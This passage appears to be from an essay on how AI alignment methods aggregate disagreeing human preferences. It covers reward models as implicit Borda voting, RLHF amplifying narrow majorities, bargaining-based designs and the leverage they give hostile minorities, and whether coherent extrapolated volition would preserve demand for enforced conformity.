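Once raters have compared pairs of answers, a chatbot's developers usually fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score r. The usual version is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer z depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Finally, the developers train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting version.

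This method treats disagreement as random error around one shared opinion. If raters disagree because their values differ, fitting their scores combines those values. An and Du (2026) make the general point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the measure of error that training reduces acts as an implicit aggregation rule.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that in this case the rule is the Borda count. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals the rate at which raters chose it. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is their Borda order.

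The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models must also score answers that no rater has seen, which can break the guarantee. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues showing that a simple reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better.

The Borda count has a weakness that matters for the common code. In calm times, 57 of the 100 people prefer freedom. Now add a slightly stricter draft of the code, which everybody likes a little less than the original. The 43 supporters rank the code first, the stricter draft second and freedom third. The other 57 rank freedom first, the code second and the stricter draft third. With two points for first place and one for second, the scores are:

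- code: (43 × 2) + (57 × 1) = 143
- freedom: 57 × 2 = 114
- stricter draft: 43 × 1 = 43

The code wins without gaining any supporters because everyone now ranks it above the stricter draft. Freedom still beats both drafts in head-to-head votes, so a rule that met the Condorcet criterion would choose freedom.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Halpern and colleagues point out that the answers raters compare come from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of the same few answers. The number of versions depends on how developers sample and filter the answers, and it can change the scores. Giving less weight to answers with many close neighbors reduces the problem, but someone must then decide which answers count as close. If developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores, the answers are ranked by how many head-to-head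 contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Freedom would win under that rule, but the size of each majority would no longer matter.

### How a small majority becomes a near-certain answer

The last stage of training can turn a modest lead into near certainty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive how often a fully trained model gives each of two competing answers:

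π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × p^(1/β)

Here π(y) is how often the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) is how often the starting model gave it, and p is the share of raters who prefer it. β is the strength of the penalty for differing from the starting model. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. With β at 0.1, a split of 80 to 20 percent becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001 percent.

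Suppose the starting model is neutral about the common code and β is 0.1. In calm times, the split of 57 to 43 produces a model that favors freedom about 94 percent of the time. After 13 conversions, the split of 56 to 44 produces one that favors the code about 92 percent of the time. Even if the starting model had favored freedom nine times out of ten, the model trained on the converted raters would still favor the code, though only about 55 percent of the time.

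Without any penalty, the trained model would always give the highest-scoring answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse", a term from Xiao and colleagues, who found that it most affects groups that are underrepresented in the data.

Amplifying the majority can be useful when disagreement is only noise. In one popular set of ratings, raters disagreed with each other 37 percent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues report that researchers attribute much of this to chance. They also offer a training method that can reproduce the population's actual split, although in their tests quality began to fall before the match became exact. Proportional answers would suit a chatbot that describes public opinion much better than an AI that makes rules. After the 13 conversions, a rule-making AI would enforce the code at random 56 percent of the time, which would satisfy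 neither its supporters nor its opponents.

Training may also damage a model's ability to express the losing view when someone asks for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to always favour one side in everyday dilemmas along six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose that side on nearly all new questions, even those about work and family life, topics the training had excluded.

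As training continued, the models also became worse at answering from the opposite side when instructed to. They failed mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, and rarely because they recognized the right answer but refused to give it. Extra training on that skill alone restored much of what they had lost.

These experiments don't show what a 56 to 44 split would do, because every training example in the main runs favored the same side. If narrower majorities also cause the damage, it could affect people on either side of the dispute. A model trained just after an attack might argue badly for freedom, and one trained in a calm, liberal period might be just as bad at helping someone who values unity.

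### What a comparison leaves out

A rater who chooses between two answers doesn't report how much the choice matters to her. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that she can't separate what she wants for herself from what she thinks is good for the public. Someone who dislikes headscarves and someone who wants the state to ban them could therefore give exactly the same ratings.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show the effect with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

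Some information about preference strength gets through, because people who care more choose more consistently. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a preference strength of 1 picks her own side 73 percent of the time, and someone with a strength of 3 does so 95 percent of the time. After 13 conversions, freedom would then win just over half of the comparisons, even though 56 of the 100 people prefer the code. But this protection is weak and disappears if everyone chooses reliably.

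Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility can be lost because of the missing information. They compare the highest average utility that any policy could achieve with the average that a training method achieves in the worst case. The result depends on how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in utility. At a sharpness of 10, if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best average. Standard feedback training can fall to about a tenth, and the penalty for straying from the starting model can make it far worse. Nash learning, which uses head-to-head results directly instead of scores, gets close to the theoretical limit. But when a Condorcet winner exists, Nash learning without that penalty always chooses it, so it would not help Cederborg's 49 percent.

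Developers could collect better information about raters. Halpern and colleagues cite research suggesting that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one that is bitterly divided. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that training a single model to serve the average of several types of user requires extra information about the raters. For a common code, that would probably mean recording which raters belong to the groups it would punish, which could be dangerous if the code later passed.

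### Tests with real ratings

Evidence from actual raters confirms that the choice of rule matters, but gives less support to the worst cases. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender. Raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers. Training on every rating reduced toxic language by about 53 percent more than training on majority verdicts, presumably because a majority verdict discards the objections of the few people who found an answer offensive.

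The choice of raters mattered less. A model trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than one trained on conservatives' ratings. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), a small controlled test, also found that averaging serves minority groups worse. It traces the problem to how developers set up the reward model, so corrections after release would address its effects but not its cause.

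Many close majorities may be artifacts of inconsistent ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A 56-to-44 split could easily be reversed this way, yet training might still turn it into a near-certain answer.

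In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) looked for the most dangerous pattern, in which a large majority with a weak preference overrides a few people who feel strongly. They didn't find it in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars or chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what was better and differed only in how much it mattered to them.

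This supports the view that the danger is small, at least for everyday decisions. But even without the worst case, feedback training, a sum of utilities and a random choice of decision-maker each left some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers worse off than if the model had chosen at random. And none of the four datasets was about punishing people for how they live, where a mild majority preference is most likely to conflict with a strong minority one.

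## What bargaining rules pass on

Under separate majority votes, people can't give way on issues they hardly care about in return for getting their way on issues they care about deeply. Bargaining allows such trades. If each person has a delegate and the delegates negotiate over many questions at once, a minority can concentrate its influence on the few questions that matter most to it.

Suppose the hundred people deciding on the common code must also decide whether schools should start each day with a ceremony of national unity. After the scare, 56 people want both, and each of them values the ceremony at 3 units and the code at 1. The other 44 want neither, and each of them values avoiding the code at 3 units and avoiding the ceremony at 1. Majority votes would give the 56 both and the 44 nothing. If the two sides agreed to have the ceremony without the code, everyone would get 3 of a possible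 4 units. People who value unity would get what they value most, and nobody would be punished for how they dress.

But the 56 have no reason to agree while they are certain of winning both votes.

### A parliament of delegates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to remove that certainty in *Moral uncertainty* (2009), though for a different problem, how one person should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is correct. In his model, each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning. Unknown to them, the parliament always adopts the option with the most votes. Someone who gives 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to utilitarianism might then live selfishly but donate part of her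 income to a cause that utilitarians consider especially important.

If the delegates can't agree, each votes for their own favorite. They expect the result to be the same as picking one delegate at random to decide alone, so this fallback is called the random-dictator baseline. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) think "dictator" is misleading because they expect delegates to make deals before the vote. The fallback still determines which deals are acceptable, since no delegate will accept a deal that is worse for them than the random pick.

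With this baseline, both sides prefer the trade over the ceremony and the code to the draw. The trade gives each side 3 units, while the draw is worth 0.56 × 4 = 2.24 units to the supporters and 0.44 × 4 = 1.76 to the opponents. Both sides would also have preferred the trade in calm times, when the code had only 43 supporters, so the 13 conversions that reverse a majority vote don't change the bargain. But activation could prevent the trade. If anger made the code worth 3 units to its supporters instead of 1, the draw would be worth 0.56 × 6 = 3.36 units to them, and they would refuse the trade.

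Parties also need something to trade if bargaining is to reflect how strongly they feel. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) shows that when two parties face only two options, and each party's fallback is its worse option, the standard solution gives each a chance of winning proportional to its weight, regardless of how strongly it feels. If the AI settled the code separately from other issues, the 15 people the code would punish would get no extra protection from having more to lose.

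### What a hostile minority can demand

Yudkowsky adopted the parliamentary model for CEV, with delegates representing people instead of moral theories. His Arbital page gives the example of animal-rights activists, who shouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

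Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that moving from bargaining among moral theories to bargaining among people introduces a danger. It would be very surprising if a delegate for one of the moral theories that a person finds plausible wanted to hurt the others. Among billions of people, some certainly want to hurt others, and the random-dictator baseline gives them an advantage because the other delegates will make concessions to keep them from being picked as dictator.

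Yudkowsky's own example shows how this works. Suppose 1 percent of the population would create a hell for everyone else. For the other 99 percent, a future with nothing in it is worth 0, their ideal future is worth +1 and the hell is worth −100. If the delegates fail to agree, the 99 percent expect

0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The other 99 percent would be better off with 0, so they would rather let the 1 percent have all the world's resources, as long as it creates no hell. More generally, if a share q of the population wants to inflict a harm of size H, everyone else would give up at most q(1 + H) to prevent it, where 1 means everything they hoped for. With q at 1 percent, a group whose ideal future is worth nothing to others (H = 0) can demand up to 0.01, which matches its share of the population. A group that would inflict a harm of 10 can demand up to 0.11, and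 one that would inflict a harm of 99 can demand everything.

In Bostrom's version, the 99 percent would make this sacrifice to avoid a draw that never takes place. If the talks failed and they all voted for the same future, they would win.

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament resists fanaticism because a theory can't gain influence by treating more decisions as high-stakes. This holds for what a delegate thinks is at stake for itself, but a hostile group still gains influence, because its wishes raise the stakes for everyone else.

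The calculation gives the most the majority would concede, which may be far more than it has to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the agreement that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u is what a party gets from the agreement, d is what it expects from the fallback and p is its share of the delegates. They apply the formula to moral theories, but it also works for Yudkowsky's two groups. If the sides can divide resources freely, each side's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share, and the 1 percent only slightly prefers creating a hell to having all the resources for itself, then the 1 percent gets about 2 percent of the resources, twice its proportional share. If the hell were worth −1,000 to the others, the smaller group would get 11 percent, and at −10,000 it would get everything.

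If the delegates bargained as Nash's solution predicts, a small group would therefore gain less than Yudkowsky's numbers imply, though a united group that refused to compromise might get closer to the limit. His conclusion still holds, because nobody knows how bad a future a superintelligence could create, and −10,000 may understate how bad endless torment would be.

Yudkowsky conceded, in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, that Cederborg had given more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

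### Wanting order and wanting punishment

The size of this advantage depends on what people would do if they could decide alone. Someone who wants quiet streets and shared customs might impose a future that others find dull but livable. In the formula her H is close to zero, or negative, so she gains little beyond her one vote. If she sees punishment only as a means to order, she would accept an AI that achieved order without it. Someone who wants heretics to suffer as an end in itself has a much larger H. Someone who would enforce conformity with prison sentences falls in between, because prison seriously harms the people targeted even if nobody enjoys their suffering.

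People who want suffering for its own sake can have different motives. *David Althaus's Shortform* mentions sadists, who enjoy inflicting it, and fanatics, who believe that extreme suffering for wrongdoers is morally good. Althaus finds the fanatics perhaps more worrying, because they may count everyone who rejects their ideology as a wrongdoer.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* provides the best available estimate of how many people hold such wishes. It reports an online survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 remained after quality checks. Respondents counted as seriously punitive only if they said that we should create hell if it didn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 percent met this standard in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and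 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Even if all of these Americans were among the 35 percent who scored high on PRRI's 2025 authoritarianism scale, they would make up at most two-fifths of that group, so most people who want order don't seem to want this. Believing in hell doesn't imply wanting it either. ChurchLeaders' *Lifeway Research* reports that 59 percent of Americans think hell is a real place where certain people will be punished forever, but many believers would consider it blasphemy for humans to build one.

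The survey probably overstates the number of people who would act on such a wish. Its samples weren't representative, and answers to strange hypothetical questions are unreliable. In a majority vote this uncertainty would hardly matter, because a minority of 14 percent would lose whether or not it was sincere. It also matters little under the random-dictator baseline, because even a very small minority can have a large effect on the bargain. If the true American figure were 1.1 percent, a tenth of the lower estimate, the rest of the population would still give up everything to avoid a harm of about 90, and eternal torment is surely worse than that.

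The punitive respondents are less dangerous than Yudkowsky's 1 percent in one way, because they want to punish only evil people rather than everyone. Only a quarter of all respondents thought that 7 percent or more of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, so most people presumably see the guilty as a small minority. A citizen who was sure nobody would call her evil would concede little on her own account. The burden would fall mainly on people with reason to fear the label, such as religious dissenters, and on anyone who cared what happened to them.

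Some fanatics might also gain nothing because they refuse to bargain. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes people who treat any compromise over sacred values as betrayal. In Bostrom's parliament, their delegates would turn down every offer and then lose the vote. The delegates who gain are those hostile enough to frighten the others but still willing to accept concessions.

### Changing the baseline

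One proposed fix keeps the random draw but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make nobody worse off. This would rule out creating a hell. Cederborg objects that it would also rule out every other option, because whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, makes someone in a large population worse off.

That objection goes slightly too far. If "worse off" means worse off than if the AI did nothing, then doing nothing always qualifies. A very capable AI could also compensate many of the people who would otherwise lose from a change. But among eight billion people, there is almost certainly a zealot who regards any tolerant future as a loss and whom no payment would satisfy, and that person could block every change.

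Designers could instead keep the bargaining and replace the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three fallbacks: the random dictator, doing nothing, and a hypothetical point at which every party gets its own worst outcome. The table shows the results of the Nash formula for Yudkowsky's example under each, with the same assumptions as before. In the last column, the 1 percent values creating a hell 50 times as highly as having all the resources for itself.

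| Fallback if talks fail | Share of resources for the 1 percent, if it slightly prefers a hell | Share if it prefers a hell 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 1% | 1% |
| Random dictator | 2% | 51% |
| Everyone's worst outcome | 100% | 100% |

Doing nothing looks like the best fallback by far, because hostile wishes bring no advantage. But nobody would agree to less than they would have without the AI, so this fallback amounts to the Pareto restriction and has the same problem with zealots. It also favors whoever benefits from present arrangements. In a country that already punishes people for leaving the faith, doing nothing keeps the punishment in place, so supporters of the punishment could demand something in return for ending it.

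Another fix removes the randomness, so that delegates know the option with the most votes will win. A tiny hateful group then loses its leverage, but Cederborg points out that a united majority of 51 percent can again do whatever it likes to the rest. The hostile 1 percent exploits the same randomness that gave the 44 opponents of the code their bargaining power. Cederborg concludes that the problem is building an AI that does what a group wants while giving individuals no real say over the goals that concern them.

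### Rescaling people's preferences

Putting everyone's utilities on a common scale does not fix a bargain, because each delegate compares only her own gains and losses. If Yudkowsky's 99 percent divided all their utilities by 100, they would still choose surrender over the draw. Rescaling matters only if designers replace bargaining with adding up utilities.

Newberry and Ord cite research that found equalizing the variance to be the most promising method for moral theories. When applied to people, the same method gives power to single-minded zealots like Cederborg's Bob and makes people's influence depend on which options are under consideration.

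Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this second problem with a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally. He is considering three reasonable proposals when he receives a fourth, to inject rats with one random chemical after another for migraine research. The new proposal ranks below one of the original three on both moral theories he takes seriously, so it should make no difference. But it scores terribly on the theory that animals matter, which greatly increases the spread of that theory's scores. With their numbers, equalizing the spread between the theories cuts that theory's weight in the choice among the original three to about a seventh of what it was.

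They suggest measuring the spread only across options that aren't worse for everyone than some alternative. This would exclude the rat experiment but not persecution, because persecution is the persecutors' favorite option. Including it would reduce its victims' influence over taxes, schools and everything else, and the more they had to fear from it, the more influence they would lose.

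## Whether the preference survives reflection

Voting, averaging and bargaining all start from wishes people already have, whereas coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would first work out what people would want after reflection. If most supporters of the common code of dress, worship and speech would drop the idea on reflection, an AI using CEV would inherit little demand for it.

### What each clause does to a wish for conformity

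*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is for whichever box holds the diamond. CEV applies the same reasoning to everyone alive, with four clauses describing how to get from what people decide now to what they would want.

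"Knew more" covers cases like the diamond. A supporter of the common code who thinks it would prevent riots might drop it on learning that it wouldn't. But the clause wouldn't change the preference of a man who simply dislikes seeing his neighbors worship differently, since he isn't mistaken about any fact. Knowledge could even increase demand. The normative threat that Stenner describes comes from failing leaders and disagreement over values, and both are often real. An extrapolated citizen who knew everything the AI knew would know about every concealed scandal and every unorthodox belief his neighbors kept private.

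"Thought faster" includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought. Supporters of the code might also find a way to have quiet streets without punishing anyone. In her essay for HOPE not hate, Stenner traces the predisposition mainly to a lack of openness to experience and to limited cognitive ability, which make people less willing and less able to deal with complexity. Faster thinking would help only with the ability, since a person could follow every detail of a complicated society and still dislike living in it.

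"Were more the people we wished we were" lets people's ideals correct their impulses. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI would not count the murder as his volition. Arbital has a milder example that is closer to the common code. A man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are kind. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change his mind.

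Both examples work because the man already disapproves of his hidden motive. Someone who considers anger at blasphemers righteous could read the same printout with satisfaction. And if he wishes he were more obedient and less tempted by doubt, becoming that person would strengthen his support for the code.

"Had grown up farther together" means the AI would model how people influence one another, instead of extrapolating each person in isolation. Yudkowsky hopes this would capture the social forces that make people nicer, and he would let the AI ignore some others, such as the pull of trashy television. The effect on the code depends on whom people grow up with and how they meet.

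Believers in enforced conformity could accept all of this in advance. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and fear getting it wrong. He thinks they would want him to extrapolate everyone far enough for all humanity to accept Islam, as they expect it would. A liberal could support the same procedure, expecting the programmers to become liberals, though at most one of them could be right.

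### Ten percent against sixty

Yudkowsky would have the AI act on extrapolated wishes only to the extent that they show "coherence", meaning strong agreement among many people without strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they hold the wish with stronger feelings or a more settled philosophy, and falls as more people disagree. A self-contradictory wish, which he calls muddled, carries less force, so a strong preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a muddled one of 60 percent.

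He gives no formula, but a simple version would multiply the number of people by the strength and clarity of their wish. With invented values for both:

- the 60 percent: 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30
- the 10 percent: 10 × 4 × 1 = 40

This would help the people the code would punish, because most of them would object strongly and consistently. It would also help zealots, because a doctrine that theologians have refined for centuries is a settled philosophy, while a tolerant person who half wishes her neighbors behaved better may count as muddled.

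The proposal limits what zealots could do with this advantage, because countering coherence should be easier than creating it, and the AI should accept a "no" more readily than a "yes". A determined 10 percent could therefore stop the AI from acting but could hardly make it impose a code. Inaction would still satisfy zealots who want to keep an existing punishment, as it would in a bargain.

The required level of agreement also depends on how much of the future a wish would rule out. Yudkowsky would demand more consensus for steering humanity into a narrow set of futures than for steering it away from such a set. A world in which everyone dresses and worships alike is a very narrow target, so it would need overwhelming support. A ban on one rite of one small sect rules out far less and would presumably need less agreement. The sect's members might object strongly, but there would be few of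 them, so the smallest groups would have the weakest protection, as they do under a sum of utilities.

Arbital proposes that the AI leave matters alone where people's wishes don't cohere. Nearly everyone would want it to prevent human extinction, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it shouldn't interfere with those. A liberal sees dress and worship the same way, as personal choices. Someone who thinks a community needs shared customs can fairly object that inaction isn't neutral, because it gives the liberal what she wanted, even if it does less damage than intervening.

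Yudkowsky already doubted these rules when he published them. He worried that if every change needed broad agreement, humanity might never escape the programmers' mistakes, so he suggested that a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the whole process. A large extrapolated majority could then abolish the rule that protected everyone else from it. He treated the coherence rules as features that might suit a pleasant future society, and would keep them in the starting design only if they didn't get in the way of better ones.

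### The tyranny of the extrapolated majority

Yudkowsky objects to giving each person her own extrapolated wish, which would seem to avoid this danger, because it would make the programmers' first choice permanent. A collective process can later decide to let individuals go their own way, but separate individuals could not change the rules that separate them. He also asks whether people are sure they don't want a tyranny of the 95 percent majority. For example, an infant's extrapolated wishes might not include growing into an ordinary human being, and most adults would want to overrule the infant.

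The infant example supports some collective authority over those who can't yet judge for themselves, but it is a poor argument for authority over adults who dress differently. The same paper raises a bigger problem for the argument about permanence. Yudkowsky accepts that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, or to ensure they grew up to resemble the majority. The 20 percent could not undo either decision. A collective start can therefore also make a mistake permanent, and nobody has shown that this risk is the smaller one.

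A libertarian-leaning questioner felt that some rights should hold whatever the majority thinks. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and that if he wrote a bill of rights into the AI himself, he would be taking over the world. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would adopt one anyway. He added that if he drew up ten rights, at least three would be wrong. The risk of such errors is a reason to make the rights amendable, but a weaker reason to start without any, because the correct ones might prevent a catastrophe.

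A blunter worry is that other people are "rotten bastards" whose extrapolated wishes would be no better than their present ones. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who says this must be judging people against a nicer standard, and that the standard came from a human mind. CEV would extrapolate people's capacity to look at a bad outcome and say "yuck".

This shows that at least one person has the standard, but not that most people do. Yudkowsky admits that perhaps only 20 percent of people are nice in the relevant sense, and he calls his own impression to the contrary "worthless reasoning". A selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since the voters themselves would lose nothing.

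The people whom the common code would punish already exist and take part in the process, so their self-interest gives them some protection. But the code's supporters need not be selfish. Stenner describes authoritarian people as intensely concerned with the group, and a believer may want to punish heresy for the heretic's own good. A fallback later added on Arbital, one of several checks on CEV's output, would drop the parts of people that care nothing for others' welfare. It would exclude a would-be slave owner but probably not the believer.

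### The argument that reflection would help

Yudkowsky is hopeful partly because of history. He points out that many people alive can remember when Black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and he expects future generations to be just as appalled by something that seems normal now. For authoritarian demand in particular, the optimistic argument runs like this:

1. People want conformity enforced because they have false beliefs about danger.
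2. Reflection would correct those beliefs.
3. Once the fear had gone, people would disown what it made them want.

The argument fits conversion well, since that part of the demand seems to fade with the danger even without reflection. If reflection removed all 13 converts to the common code, CEV would cancel the effect of the scare, which would be a real improvement on a system that consulted people in the week after an attack.

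It is harder to tell whether the preference would survive reflection among the 43 people who support the code even in calm times. PRRI's 2025 survey found some evidence that beliefs drive their demand. Americans who agreed that immigrants are invading the country and replacing its cultural and ethnic identity were about twice as likely as others to score high on the RWA scale, even after PRRI accounted for party, religion and education. Money worries had no meaningful connection to high scores. But this "Great Replacement" belief combines a factual claim with a complaint about cultural change, and correcting the claim might not remove the complaint. The preference may also come before the belief, since people who already want uniformity may find the theory attractive.

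In her HOPE not hate essay, Stenner writes that authoritarian people aren't habitual worriers and are no more likely than others to perceive threats, but react more strongly when they do. The British surveys from before the Manchester bombing partly contradict her, since authoritarian people already worried more about terrorism. Even so, she would expect their wish for sameness to outlast any correction of their beliefs about danger, because she thinks they can no more give it up than others can give up their love of diversity.

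Experiments that correct people's beliefs have had mixed results. In 2019 Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported seven survey experiments on Americans, who tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. Accurate figures improved people's estimates but hardly changed their views on immigration. Many people's views do not seem to have depended on the false number.

In 2023, Alia Braley and colleagues had more success correcting a different mistake. Democrats and Republicans both overestimated how willing the other side was to break democratic rules. After learning what their opponents had actually said, people became more committed to the rules and less willing to vote for candidates who would break them. The mistaken belief was a reason for the preference, since someone who expects the other side to cheat may want to cheat first. Reflection should therefore reduce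 demand for authoritarian order most among people who want coercion as a defense, and much less among those who want everyone to live alike.

Not everyone accepts that a wiser version of a person may overrule her. Yudkowsky himself thinks people shouldn't overrule each other on these grounds. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks others should accept that, because human beings predict each other badly and enjoy meddling too much. He exempts the AI because it would predict far better, but that might not reassure a woman who values shared customs. Stenner argues that the needs of people like her carry the same weight as anyone else's, and that a democracy should make room for them instead of trying to convert them.

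### What education changes

No experiment can show what people would want after extended reflection. Education is a weak substitute for that reflection, but it gives people knowledge, practice in reasoning and contact with new people, and researchers have studied it in large samples. In PRRI's 2025 survey, 41 percent of Americans without a four-year degree scored high on the RWA scale, compared with 24 percent of those with one. If degrees caused the whole gap, giving everyone a degree would lower the national figure from 35 percent to 24.

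Education probably causes only part of the link between schooling and lower authoritarianism, because people who go to university already differ from those who don't. *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism* (Eftedal, Kleppesto et al., 2026) examined this link in 1,264 Norwegian twins. Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same home, so if the better-educated twin is less authoritarian, neither genes nor home can be the reason. In the study's model, genes accounted for 25 percent of the link and surroundings that the twins shared accounted for 47 percent. The remaining 28 percent could be an effect of education, or of other experiences that only one twin had.

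If the same proportion held in the United States, education would account for about 5 points of the 17-point gap. PRRI's figures imply that roughly 65 percent of respondents had no degree, so giving them all one would lower the national figure by about 3 points, from 35 percent to 32. These estimates are rough. *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the twins were between 55 and 70 years old, and their schooling may have had little in common with an American degree today. Twin comparisons can also understate the effect of education when people's schooling is recorded inaccurately.

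British researchers have disagreed over the same question. Scott (2022), in *Does university make you more liberal?*, tracked how individuals in the 1970 British Cohort Study changed when they graduated, and found that a degree reduced authoritarianism and racial prejudice. Elizabeth Simon compared siblings and called the link between university and political values "largely spurious", according to Times Higher Education's *Theory that university makes people liberal ‘spurious’*. The two results may be compatible. Simon measured support for gender equality and environmentalism, according to Wonkhe's *Universities as left wing madrassas are a myth*, and people could change their views on punishing nonconformists without changing their views on those issues.

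Twin studies elsewhere in Scandinavia also disagree. Hebbelstrup, Weinschenk and colleagues, in *Educational attainment has a causal effect on economic, but not social ideology*, found that education changed Danish twins' views on economics but not on social questions. A Swedish replication, *It matters what and where we measure*, found markedly different results, which also varied with the exact definition of ideology.

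### Reforms that kept children in school

Raising the school-leaving age creates a natural experiment, because children born just after a cutoff must stay in school longer than otherwise similar children born just before it. Cavaille and Marshall (2018), in *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, studied six such reforms in five Western European countries. People who had to stay at least a year longer were later less opposed to immigration and felt less close to far-right parties. In West Germany, *Does Education Affect Attitudes Towards Immigration?* (2018) found that an extra year of schooling lowered the chance of being very concerned about immigration by about six percentage points. *Triangulating the relationship between education and attitudes toward immigration* found a modest effect in identical twins but an uncertain one from a Swedish reform.

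Attitudes to immigration are only a proxy for wanting conformity. *Educating Democrats or Autocrats?* (Österman and Robinson, 2022) measured something closer to demand for authoritarian order and found less change. It compared people born up to seven years before and after the cutoffs for 17 education reforms in 13 European countries. The reforms added about 0.6 years of schooling. The extra schooling had no effect on whether people thought democracy was the best form of government, or on an index of complaints about democracy, one of which is that democracies are bad at maintaining order.

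The extra schooling did affect how satisfied people were with the way democracy was developing in their country. On a four-point scale, satisfaction rose by 0.08 points among people who stayed longer in schools in democracies. It fell by 0.10 points among those who stayed longer in schools under the dictatorships of Hungary, Poland, Portugal and Spain, although this second estimate is less certain. Österman and Robinson can't tell whether the extra time or the curriculum changes that often came with it caused these effects.

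Either way, the result makes it harder to say what people would want if they "knew more". Dictatorships and democracies both taught children reading and arithmetic, yet decades later the children responded differently to living in a democracy. An AI that extrapolated people's preferences would have to decide in what order to introduce facts and which arguments to present with them. If those decisions affect the conclusions people reach, some of what looks like humanity's considered judgment would come from the AI's teaching.

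The evidence on intelligence, which bears on "thought faster", is also weaker than it first appears. Ruks, Kandler and colleagues (2026), in *Reconsidering the Relationship Between Intelligence and Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, used data on 6,144 German twins to test whether IQ predicted authoritarianism four years later. It did across the whole sample, but comparisons within identical pairs showed that other factors, partly genetic, had substantially inflated the link. The range of human IQ is also tiny compared with the increase in speed that CEV imagines, so the finding is weak evidence of what a much faster mind would want.

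### Inherited differences

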